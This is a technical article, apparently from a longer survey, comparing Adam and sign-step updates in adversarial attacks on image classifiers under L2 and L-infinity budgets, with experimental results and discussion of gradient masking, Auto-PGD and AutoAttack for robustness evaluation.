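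The attacker can avoid the problem by lowering κ, multiplying the loss by a large number, or dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, as Yin and colleagues do. Their images have 268,203 numbers, so this division makes the gradient's average absolute entry about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times their stability constant.

Old gradients can also shrink Adam's steps. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 1 on the first step and 0.01 on every step after that. By step 100, the first gradient has almost no effect on m̂, which is about 0.01, but its square still raises √v̂ to about 0.098. The pixel therefore moves by only about a tenth of α.

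The reverse can happen when gradients grow, as they do when an attack with the cross-entropy loss lowers the model's confidence. If a pixel's gradient is close to zero for 100 steps and then 1 for ten steps, m̂ rises to 0.65 while √v̂ reaches only 0.31, so the pixel moves by about 2.1α. Kingma and Ba describe α as an approximate upper limit on each entry's step. In their extreme case, the gradient has been zero on every step except the current one, and the step can be up to about 3.2α with the default settings. An attack of 100 steps is too short to reach 3.2α.

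### Damping oscillation and noise

The same memory can help when a sign attack oscillates. In the third section's example, the loss was 3a − (b − 0.2)², and sign steps of 0.5 moved b back and forth between 0 and 0.5 forever. Adam's first step also moves b from 0 to 0.5, where the gradient becomes negative. Its average still contains the earlier positive gradient, so the second step moves b by only 0.12, to 0.38. The third step takes b to 0.15.

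If the model made errors only when b was between 0.1 and 0.3, Adam would find one on its third step, while the sign attack never would. Adam then overshoots almost to 0 and oscillates around 0.2 with shrinking amplitude. A sign attack can also settle if its step size decreases over time, so a fair comparison should give both attacks a step-size schedule.

Kingma and Ba call m̂ / √v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio and note that it usually falls towards zero near an optimum, which shortens the steps automatically. In a constrained attack, this helps only the pixels that need to settle inside their limits, such as b in the example. At an L-infinity maximum, a pixel at its limit usually still has a nonzero gradient pushing it outward, so its ratio stays near 1 and clipping keeps the pixel in place.

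Some defences make random choices each time the model runs, which can make the gradient noisy. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 and each measurement adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A sign step then points the wrong way 37% of the time, and the pixel's average progress is 0.26α per step. After a long run, Adam's average progress is about 1 / √(1² + 3²), or 0.32α, per step, and its individual steps vary less. But averaging mostly spreads the noise over several steps rather than removing it. Over 100 steps, the total random drift is close to 10α for both methods, so Adam's advantage is modest. An ordinary deterministic model has no such noise, so averaging helps only with gradients that change as the perturbation moves.

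### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Adam's best-known use in this field is in an L2 attack, yet that attack avoids the problem of settling on the sign direction. Instead of projecting into a ball, Carlini and Wagner add the squared length of the perturbation to the quantity that Adam minimizes:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Their version is targeted. The function f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, or zero if the target class already has the highest logit. The constant c sets the weight on reaching the target class relative to keeping the perturbation small.

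To keep pixels valid, they write each one as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and let Adam change w. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

The best c differs between images. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, because a large c makes the early steps reduce f greedily and do little to limit the distance. They find it by a modified binary search. In their comparison of objective functions, the search took 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam iterations, or 200,000 gradients per image, although they report that Adam usually got within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, and suggests fixing c to save time.

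Adam's rescaling does no harm here because the problem no longer has an L2 boundary. Adam stops only where the gradient of the whole objective is zero, and dividing an entry by a positive number cannot make it zero if it wasn't before. If f is differentiable at the stopping point and every pixel can still move, then

2δ + c∇f = 0, so δ = −(c/2)∇f

The perturbation is therefore proportional to the gradient, as it should be under L2. If the attack stops exactly where f becomes zero, the proportionality constant lies between 0 and c/2, because f has a kink there.

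Suppose f = −g · δ, with g = (10, 1, 1, 1), c = 0.2 and no pixel limits. The first Adam step still changes all four entries equally. But the penalty balances the gain when the last three entries reach 0.1 and the first reaches 1, so Adam ends at (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This is parallel to g because the penalty restores the proportions that Adam's divisors removed.

This fits Carlini and Wagner's comparison of three optimizers. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all reached solutions of identical quality, but Adam was substantially faster. In theory, the three methods should differ mainly in speed on an unconstrained objective, because they have the same stationary points.

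They also tested clipping the pixels after each Adam step instead of the hyperbolic tangent. They warn that clipping can work poorly with optimizers that have momentum, because it changes the input outside the optimizer's own update. With their best objective function on MNIST, however, clipping made almost no difference. For an average target class, the average L2 distance was 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with the hyperbolic tangent. For the hardest target class, the distances were 5.89 and 6.03, respectively. Pixel limits form a box, like the L-infinity ball, so this result agrees with the finding above that positive rescaling leaves a clipped method's stationary points unchanged.

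### Projecting in Adam's own metric

A fixed-budget L2 attack can keep Adam's step if it changes the projection to match. *MAdam* (2026) writes the step as m̂ divided by a diagonal metric, whose entries are Mᵢ = √v̂ᵢ + κ. A metric is a way of measuring distance, and in this one a move of hᵢ in entry i has a squared length of Mᵢhᵢ². Adam's step is the h that maximizes

m̂ · h − (M₁h₁² + … + M_d h_d²) / 2α

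Adam's update is unnormalized steepest ascent, as in the second section, with Adam's metric in place of the Euclidean norm and m̂ in place of the gradient. The metric gives more weight to changes in pixels with large past gradients, so Adam moves those pixels less than it would based on their gradients alone.

Ordinary rescaling finds the nearest point in the ball by Euclidean distance, which doesn't match this cost. The matching projection takes the perturbation z after the step and finds the w in the ball that minimizes

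M₁(w₁ − z₁)² + … + M_d(w_d − z_d)²

*Adapt or Forget* (2026) proves that, for a convex constraint set, a gradient step followed by this kind of projection leaves a point unchanged if and only if the point is stationary. *A Tale of Two Geometries* (2025) uses the same kind of projection in an accelerated adaptive algorithm.

*ZO-AdaMM* explains this geometrically. Stretching each coordinate by √Mᵢ turns Adam's step into an ordinary gradient step and the matching projection into an ordinary Euclidean one. The stretch turns an L-infinity ball into a box with unequal sides, for which clipping is still the correct projection, but it turns an L2 ball into an ellipsoid, for which simple rescaling no longer gives the correct projection.

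The formula leads to the same conclusion. Under L-infinity, clipping minimizes every term Mᵢ(wᵢ − zᵢ)², whatever Mᵢ is. Under L2, the solution is

wᵢ = Mᵢzᵢ / (Mᵢ + λ)

where λ is zero if z is already inside the ball and otherwise the number that makes the length of w equal to ε. The length falls as λ grows, so bisection finds it. To respect pixel limits as well, the attacker can clip each wᵢ to its valid range at every trial value of λ. None of this needs extra gradients.

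If the perturbation stays at w, the step before the projection is αgᵢ / Mᵢ. Substituting zᵢ = wᵢ + αgᵢ / Mᵢ into the formula gives λwᵢ = αgᵢ, so w is proportional to the gradient. The table shows the gain for g = (10, 1, 1, 1), with a budget of 1, a step size of 0.5 and a perturbation that starts at zero.

| Step | L2-normalized step | Adam with ordinary rescaling | Adam with projection in its own metric |
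|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.07 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 10.15 | 6.50 | 9.25 |
| 3 | 10.15 | 6.50 | 10.07 |
| 4 | 10.15 | 6.50 | 10.15 |

Adam's first step gains more than the normalized step only because it is twice as long. It is a sign step of 0.5 in each of four entries, so its L2 length is 1, compared with 0.5 for the normalized step. After the second step, ordinary rescaling returns the perturbation to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the matching projection moves it to (0.83, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32).

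Researchers have used the same idea for other constrained problems. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (2017) trains networks under constraints by solving a linear system at each step, weighting each parameter's change by √v. *Proximal Adam* (2019) describes the result of an ordinary projection after an adaptive step as "feasible but not optimal". It instead computes the matching projection with an inner loop of ordinary projections, which is useful for constraints without a simple formula like the one above.

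### Other remedies

An attacker can also replace Adam's separate divisors with one for the whole image by making v a running average of ‖g‖₂² instead of each entry's square. Ordinary rescaling is then correct again, the first step is the L2-normalized step, and later steps still benefit from averaging.

Increasing κ has a similar effect, because a large constant makes the divisors more alike. For (10, 1, 1, 1), the share of the best L2 gain rises from 0.64 at κ = 10⁻⁸ to 0.83 at κ = 1 and 0.99 at κ = 10. But step length then depends on the size of the gradient, as with raw gradient steps.

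Rescaling Adam's step to a fixed L2 length, as Yin and colleagues do, would not help in an L2 attack because it changes the step's length but not its direction. On a constant gradient, the attack would still settle on the direction of the gradient's sign vector.

Another option, when the perturbation is on the boundary of the L2 ball, is to remove the part of the gradient that points straight out of the ball before passing the gradient to Adam. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), this turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into (6.75, −2.25, −2.25, −2.25). If Adam starts with its averages at zero and a step size of 0.01, it moves the perturbation to (0.51, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49) and raises the gain from 6.5 to 6.57, so the attack is no longer stuck.

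The step doesn't follow the surface exactly, and here it ends slightly inside the ball. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) explains that dividing the averaged gradient's entries by different numbers generally tilts it off a constraint's surface, even if it lay along the surface before. So an attack that uses this method still has to rescale the perturbation whenever a step leaves the ball.

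## Experiments that compare the update rules

Researchers have compared Adam with sign steps several times under L-infinity. Adam was clearly stronger on some MNIST models, but the two performed almost identically on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The L2 evidence is weaker because the attacks compared differ in much more than their update rules.

### The claim that Adam is more consistent

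Gowal and colleagues report that Adam gave the most consistent results of the optimizers they tried for L-infinity attacks and was less sensitive to the step size, but that sign steps were sometimes more efficient on models with saturating activations. These statements summarize their experience, and their tables do not compare Adam with sign steps.

They also write that the usual sign attack was sub-optimal on every model they had tested over the previous year, including models for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (house-number photographs). They define this attack as sign steps on the cross-entropy loss with a fixed step size of about ε/10. Their recommended starting point instead uses Adam, the margin loss and a step size that shrinks during the run, so any of these three changes could explain the improvement.

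For their published results, they ran a grid search over many versions of PGD on each model and kept the one with the lowest robust accuracy. The search included both Adam and the usual sign attack, but their tables don't report which optimizer the selected version used. The table below compares some of these results with the figures on the models' public leaderboards.

| Model | L-infinity budget | Leaderboard figure | Tuned PGD |
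|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 89.62% (50 runs of 100 steps) | 89.03% (50 runs of 100 steps) |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.21% (10 runs of 20 steps) | 45.18% (10 runs of 20 steps) |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 56.53% (1,000 steps) | 54.05% (20 runs of 50 steps) |

On the second model, the search lowered robust accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. The search included Adam, so switching to Adam can't have gained more than that over the leaderboard attack, at least with the losses and step sizes it tried. The gain on the TRADES model was much larger, at 2.48 points for the same number of gradients. However, the tuned attack also divided those gradients among 20 random starts, so the update rule may have contributed little to this gain.

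Gowal and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Uesato and colleagues as reaching similar conclusions about Adam. The earlier paper reports that Adam "tends to converge faster", but it gives no figures and compares Adam with the raw gradient step rather than the sign step. The raw step is a weak baseline because it shrinks with the gradient. Jonathan Uesato and Pushmeet Kohli co-wrote both papers, so the earlier one is not independent support.

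### A test on six models

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues compared the update rules more directly under L-infinity. They attacked six models with standard PGD, which uses sign steps, and with a version that differed only in using Adam. Both versions used the cross-entropy loss. They ran every attack five times on each of 1,000 images per model and tried a range of settings for each attack.

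The table shows robust accuracy under untargeted attacks. The last column is for a new attack by Brendel and colleagues, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary between the classes towards the original image. They set the budgets so that the model still classified roughly half of the images correctly under the best attack.

| Model | Budget | Standard PGD | Adam-based PGD | Boundary-following attack |
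|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, trained with a provable defence | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

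Adam's advantage was 67 and 40 images out of 1,000 on the first two models. On the other four, the two versions of PGD were within eight images of each other.

Targeted attacks gave a similar pattern. The share of images that survived was lower with Adam than with standard PGD by 5.8 points on the first model and 6.2 points on the second. Adam did better by 3.3 points on the ResNet-50 and by 0.9 points on both the distillation and logit-pairing models. Standard PGD did better by 0.2 points on the CIFAR-10 model. Across all 12 comparisons, Adam did better in nine, standard PGD did better in two, and one was a tie.

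On the adversarially trained MNIST model, the boundary-following attack lowered robust accuracy by 11.0 points more than standard PGD did, and switching PGD to Adam closed 6.7 points of that gap. On the ResNet-50, the gap was 14.0 points and Adam closed only 0.8, so something other than the choice between sign steps and Adam was limiting PGD on that model. Brendel and colleagues suggest that attacks that travel far from the class boundary can get stuck where gradients are unreliable.

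This is good evidence that Adam can beat standard PGD, but it doesn't show why. Standard PGD keeps its step size fixed, so a sign attack with shrinking steps might have narrowed the gap. Tuning could matter too, because the number of settings ranged from one to 96 across all the attacks in the study, and an attack with more settings has more chances to do well.

The study also qualifies the claim that Adam is less sensitive to the step size, since using Adam is not enough to make an attack insensitive to it. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack uses Adam, yet changing its step size by a factor of ten from the best value worsened its performance by almost 50%, and larger changes made it fail completely. PGD was less sensitive, although it also did much worse with very small steps. Carlini and Wagner's attack may be harder to tune than Adam-based PGD because it must also balance the size of the perturbation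 against the model's error.

### Near-equality on CIFAR-10

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared the update rules on four more CIFAR-10 models, all adversarially trained. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who tested raw gradient descent.) Every attack used an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of 2/255. The first four columns of results use the margin loss, and the last uses sign steps with the cross-entropy loss.

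| Model | Sign steps | Adam | Momentum | Learned rule | Sign steps, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.73% | 58.69% | 59.27% | 58.57% | 60.38% |
| Pre-training | 56.77% | 56.77% | 57.12% | 56.63% | 57.89% |
| Overfitting | 54.27% | 54.30% | 54.67% | 54.13% | 56.08% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 46.69% | 47.33% | 46.54% | 46.82% |

Robust accuracy with Adam and with sign steps never differed by more than 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.12 to 1.81 points on three of the models. A researcher who changed the loss and the optimizer together could easily have attributed the effect of the loss to Adam.

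All the update rules used the same step size, which may not have been the best for each rule. But the result agrees with that of Brendel and colleagues, who tuned each attack separately and found a tie on the CIFAR-10 model.

Momentum made the attack weaker on all four models, by 0.35 to 0.64 points. The momentum attack takes the sign of accumulated gradients, so when a pixel's gradient changes sign, the attack can keep taking full-sized steps in the old direction. Adam also averages past gradients, but its steps shrink when those gradients have opposing signs, which may be why it did not weaken the attack in the same way.

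### Why MNIST models might differ

The previous section showed that Adam and sign steps are almost identical under L-infinity if the gradient never changes. Any large difference between them must therefore come from gradients that vary within the ball or are small relative to Adam's stability constant.

Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients of several models vary. They sampled 100 random inputs from the L-infinity ball around each of ten test images and computed the gradient of every logit at each input. If a model is close to linear, these gradients lie along a few directions. The CIFAR-10 models were much closer to linear than the MNIST models, and a small MNIST network was closer to linear than two larger ones.

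Brendel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Adam had a large advantage on two of the three MNIST models and none on the CIFAR-10 model. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study measured both the variation in the gradient and Adam's advantage on the same set of models. Plotting one against the other over many models would test it directly.

### Learning an update rule

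Yang, Dong and colleagues also asked whether a computer could learn a better update rule than the ones people had designed. They replaced the sign function with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The network receives the gradient for one pixel value and its memory of that value's earlier gradients.
2. It outputs a number between −1 and 1, along with an updated memory.
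3. The attack multiplies the number by the step size, adds it to the perturbation and clips the result to the ball.

The same network handles every pixel value, so it has few parameters to learn. A sign step is the special case in which the network always outputs 1 or −1. The network can also behave like Adam by taking shorter steps when a pixel's gradients are inconsistent across iterations.

To train the network, Yang, Dong and colleagues ran attacks and adjusted its parameters to increase

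(loss at step 1 + … + loss at step T) − λ × (total squared difference between the network's outputs and the sign steps)

with λ = 0.1. The second term keeps the learned rule close to the sign step unless a different move raises the loss enough to justify it. Without this term, training was slower and produced a weaker attack. Clipping caused another difficulty. Once a pixel's perturbation reaches the edge of its allowed range, small changes to the network's output no longer affect it, so training gets no signal from that pixel. They solved this by treating clipping as if it had no effect when computing the network's training gradients.

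The learned rule in the table was trained separately for each model, but it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.14 to 0.16 points more than sign steps did. This suggests that changing the update rule in a 20-step attack would gain little on these models. However, a learned rule may not be the best possible one, and this one was penalized for straying far from the sign step.

Training a rule for every model is inconvenient, so the paper also presents a version meant to work on new models. In each round of training, the network learns from three models and has to do well on a fourth. With the same budget, step count and step size as before, this version gave a robust accuracy of 56.74% or 56.75% on the pre-training model and 46.68% or 46.69% on FastAT, depending on which models it had trained on. Ordinary sign steps gave 56.77% and 46.69%, so almost none of the advantage carried over to these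 two models.

The general version did better in longer attacks. Yang, Dong and colleagues combined it with output diversified initialization (ODI), which chooses starting points that produce varied model outputs. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, the learned rule lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 points more than ODI alone on all 12 CIFAR-10 models, eight of which were not used to train it. This gain is small compared with the drop of 0.40 to 2.38 points from switching margin-loss PGD from ordinary random starts to ODI, with the same number of steps and restarts.

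Uesato and colleagues provide different evidence that PGD misses few adversarial examples on such models. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with both Adam-based PGD and an attack that estimates slopes instead of using gradients. For only 0.2% of the images, the second attack succeeded and PGD failed. However, both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples.

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* compares other update rules on networks that predict solutions of physical equations. An attack can discard the current perturbation and jump to εs, the point of the ball farthest in the steepest direction, instead of adding a steepest step to the perturbation. This jump is a Frank-Wolfe step with a weight of 1. Jumping was fast and often strong on models of the Burgers equation and Darcy flow. On a Navier-Stokes model that repeatedly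 takes its own predictions as input, jumping could be too aggressive, and adding steps was more stable. These are regression tasks, so the study measures the increase in prediction error instead of robust accuracy.

### Does the optimizer matter much?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write that the choice of optimizer is "far less important" than the decision to use an iterative attack. They cite Mądry and colleagues for this claim but do not test it themselves.

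The measurements suggest that the number of steps matters more than the choice of update rule. On Maini and colleagues' MNIST model, going from one sign step to 100 lowered robust accuracy by almost 68 points. The largest difference between standard PGD and Adam-based PGD in Brendel and colleagues' study was 6.7 points. The two studies used different models and budgets, but these seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

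Athalye and colleagues' own attacks also succeeded for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. Seven of the nine defences they examined interfered with the attacker's gradients, and they broke six of those seven completely. They did so mainly by getting better gradients, which a different update rule could not have provided. For example, they substituted a smooth approximation for a step that had no useful derivative, or averaged over a defence's random choices.

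The choice of update rule still matters. An evaluator who used only standard PGD on the adversarially trained MNIST model would have reported a robust accuracy of 60.1% instead of 53.4%. An error of that size could easily change which of two defences looks better.

### Comparisons under L2

*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four were the single-step and iterative attacks for L2 and L-infinity. The other three were DeepFool, which uses a linear approximation to find the nearest class boundary; Carlini and Wagner's attack; and the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The CIFAR-10 tests covered 42 networks, with three architectures each trained in 14 ways.

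L2 PGD was the most effective attack when perturbations were measured in L2, and L-infinity PGD was the most effective when they were measured in L-infinity. The ranking was the same for every model and defence. This supports matching the attack to the norm, although the two versions of PGD use different constraint balls as well as different steps, so the steps alone may not explain the result.

The result is much weaker evidence about Adam, because only Carlini and Wagner's attack used it, and that attack has no L2 ball to project into. Finlay and colleagues also ran almost every attack with the default settings of Foolbox, the attack library, and they acknowledge that their finding about Carlini and Wagner's attack applies to those defaults. That attack is so sensitive to its step size that better tuning might have changed its ranking.

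Brendel and colleagues did tune it, trying up to 96 settings. They compared it with Rony and colleagues' attack, which takes L2-normalized steps while adjusting the radius. Both attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation, so the table shows the median L2 size of these perturbations, where smaller is better.

| Model | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | Rony and colleagues, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | Rony and colleagues, targeted |
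|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 4.79 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, trained with a provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 4.06 | 2.89 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

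Rony and colleagues' attack found smaller perturbations in eight of the 12 comparisons and tied in one. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, its perturbations were about half as large. But on the ResNet-50, its untargeted perturbations were about 70% larger. Rony and colleagues had reported the opposite in their own ImageNet test, so the ranking evidently depends on the model or the settings.

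Differences besides the update rule could explain these results, as they could in Rony and colleagues' own test. The table also can't show whether Adam's weakness under L2 matters in practice, because Carlini and Wagner's attack never rescales the perturbation to fit inside a ball.

### What a direct L2 test would need

Gowal and colleagues expected their L-infinity analysis to carry over to L2 but left the experiments for future work. Brendel and colleagues ran standard and Adam-based PGD only under L-infinity, and Finlay and colleagues did not include Adam-based PGD. A direct test would compare L2-normalized PGD with Adam-based PGD on the same images and models, with the same L2 budget, loss, starting points and number of gradient evaluations.

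Two more attacks would help explain any difference. Adam scales each pixel separately and uses past gradients, while the L2-normalized step does neither. The four attacks below cover every combination of these two properties, and all would use ordinary rescaling.

| | No memory | Running averages |
|---|---|---|
| One divisor for the whole image | L2-normalized step | Adam with a single divisor |
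| A separate divisor for each pixel | Sign step | Ordinary Adam |

If separate divisors are the problem, both attacks in the bottom row should do worse than those above them. If memory helps, the attacks on the right should do better than those on the left. A fifth attack, Adam with the projection that matches its metric, should then recover most of the performance that ordinary Adam loses.

Each attack would need its own step size, chosen with the same number of trial runs on a separate set of images. The range of step sizes tried would need to differ between attacks, because under L2 the same step size gives Adam a much longer first step than normalized steepest descent. Each attack should also be allowed to shrink its step size during the run. Repeating the experiment under L-infinity, with clipping in place of rescaling and the sign step as the main competitor to Adam, would show whether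 the result depends on the norm.

Detecting small differences would require a large test set. If two attacks disagree on 1% of the images, the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy is about √10 / 1,000, or 0.32 percentage points, with 1,000 images, and √100 / 10,000, or 0.1 points, with 10,000. Even then, a gap as small as the 0.04 points between Adam and sign steps on HYDRA would be indistinguishable from chance.

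Results for individual images would also help test the previous section's explanation of Adam's weakness under L2. If that explanation is right, the images that only the L2-normalized attack can break should tend to have low gain ratios.

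## Its use in robustness evaluations

An evaluator might choose normalized steepest descent for four reasons. Its step is the best first-order move in the norm under test. The step size doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so small gradients from a confident model don't slow the attack down. It has few settings. And if developers trained the model against a different attack, normalized steepest descent may find adversarial examples that the training didn't cover. These reasons are sensible, but none is evidence that it finds more adversarial examples than other attacks do.

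### The best step and the best endpoint

The first-order guarantee covers one short step, but robust accuracy depends on where the attack ends up. An untargeted attack mostly steps towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, which may be hard to reach. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Kim and Wang, using Auto-PGD, their refinement of PGD, with sign steps. Five untargeted runs from random starts left robust accuracy at 48.41%, while nine runs that each targeted a different wrong class left it at 35.93%. The targeted attack's extra runs may explain part of the gap. It also did better in 35 of 36 such comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the untargeted attack did better on six of nine MNIST models.

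Normalizing the step doesn't help if the loss gives a poor direction or if rounding has already destroyed the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD with the sign step left robust accuracy at 89.48% when it used the cross-entropy loss and at 0.49% when it used the DLR loss, which divides the margin by a difference between logits.

That case is extreme, but the loss function also mattered more than the step schedule on average. Across 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 5.47 percentage points, from 54.00% to 48.53%. Replacing fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.84 to 1.94 points, depending on the loss. In the previous section's experiments, switching from sign steps to Adam usually changed the result by less than one point, though a few gaps were larger, mostly on MNIST.

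Having few settings is an advantage only if the attack works well without tuning, and with a fixed step it often doesn't. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 models, with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss soon levelled off with all but the smallest step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. In their larger comparison, the best step size varied from model to model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that PGD evaluations are particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures and implements the attack.

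Models can overfit to the attack used in training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme form, catastrophic overfitting, which mostly affects models trained on single-step attacks. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly 0%, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. PGD exposes this failure because it searches more thoroughly, not merely because it differs from the training attack. Testing a PGD-trained model with the single-step method would also use a different attack, but the test would be weaker.

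Evaluators also often can't justify using normalized steepest descent on the grounds that it differs from the attack used in training. Standard adversarial training under L-infinity, which follows Mądry and colleagues, already uses PGD with sign steps, which is normalized steepest descent for that norm. For those models, Adam-based PGD is the attack that differs from training.

### Gradient masking

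Every attack in the PGD family follows the model's gradients, so all of them can fail when the gradients are misleading. The k-winners-take-all defence, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng published in 2020, is a well-documented example. It changes the network's activation function so that each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the model's output jump. The gradient gives the slope between these jumps but doesn't reflect the jumps themselves.

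The defence's original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Croce and Hein attacked the same model in several ways. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that improve an objective computed from the model's output scores.

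| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| Original evaluation | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four new attacks combined | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, ten runs of 10,000 queries, 500 images | 8.0% |

Square Attack uses less information about the model than Auto-PGD, yet it found adversarial examples for many more images. FAB found none, so an evaluator who ran it as a second check would have learned nothing. Even the robust accuracy measured with the attacks combined was much too high, since a longer run of Square Attack later brought robust accuracy down to 8.0% on a subset of the images.

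A narrow win for Square Attack is weaker evidence of gradient masking. On MNIST, it beat both versions of Auto-PGD on eight of nine models and tied with one version on the ninth. It reduced the robust accuracy of the model by Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD. That model was trained with standard adversarial training and has no component designed to obstruct gradients. The gradients of MNIST models tend to vary a lot within the ball, which may make any gradient-based search harder.

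Masking can also happen by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an accompanying testing tool, cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a well-established training method, can produce masked gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to remove the need to choose a step size. It keeps s, the normalized steepest direction for the chosen norm. The user sets only the number of steps. Writing P for projection onto the allowed perturbations, the attack works as follows:

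1. Set the step size α to 2ε.
2. Take a normalized step from the current perturbation and project it: z = P(δ + αs).
3. Add momentum: new δ = P(δ + 0.75(z − δ) + 0.25(δ − previous δ)). The first step skips this and moves straight to z.
4. Save the new δ if its loss is the highest so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, halve α if the loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left α unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then.
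6. After halving α, go back to the saved δ and continue from there.

Auto-PGD's initial step size is 2ε, the diameter of the ball. Under L-infinity, ignoring pixel limits, a sign step of this size followed by clipping gives ε sign(g), a corner of the cube, from any starting point in the ball. Until it first halves the step size, Auto-PGD therefore takes Frank-Wolfe steps with a weight of 0.75, plus momentum. Under L2, a step of 2ε always ends on or outside the surface of the ball, so the projection puts z on the surface.

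Momentum slows down pixels that oscillate. Away from the edge of the ball, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign eventually moves by the full α at each step, because a move of size m satisfies m = 0.75α + 0.25m. If the sign alternates at every step, the previous move points the other way, so m = 0.75α − 0.25m and each move shrinks to 0.6α. The momentum attack in the previous section does not have this damping.

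The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores the ball with large steps for at least the first fifth of the run. If it halves the step size α at every checkpoint up to step 93, α falls from 2ε to ε/64. An attack stuck in a two-step cycle, like the sign attack in the third section's example, raises the loss on only half of its steps, so it fails the 75% test and α shrinks.

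Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 L-infinity models, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Auto-PGD therefore usually beat fixed-step PGD even when the fixed step size was chosen after seeing the results.

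When Auto-PGD lost, it was mostly on models where the best fixed step was 2ε. Croce and Hein believe that these models obstruct gradients, and that steps this large amount to an informed random search. All the attacks in this comparison took sign steps, so the results support adjusting the step size but don't show whether Adam would have done better or worse.

### AutoAttack

Even with a good step size, Auto-PGD can fail because of its loss or masked gradients. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of it with FAB and Square Attack in an ensemble called AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences, 43 trained for L-infinity robustness and six for L2.

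| Component | Runs per image | Models where it beat the published evaluation | Largest shortfall against the best component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
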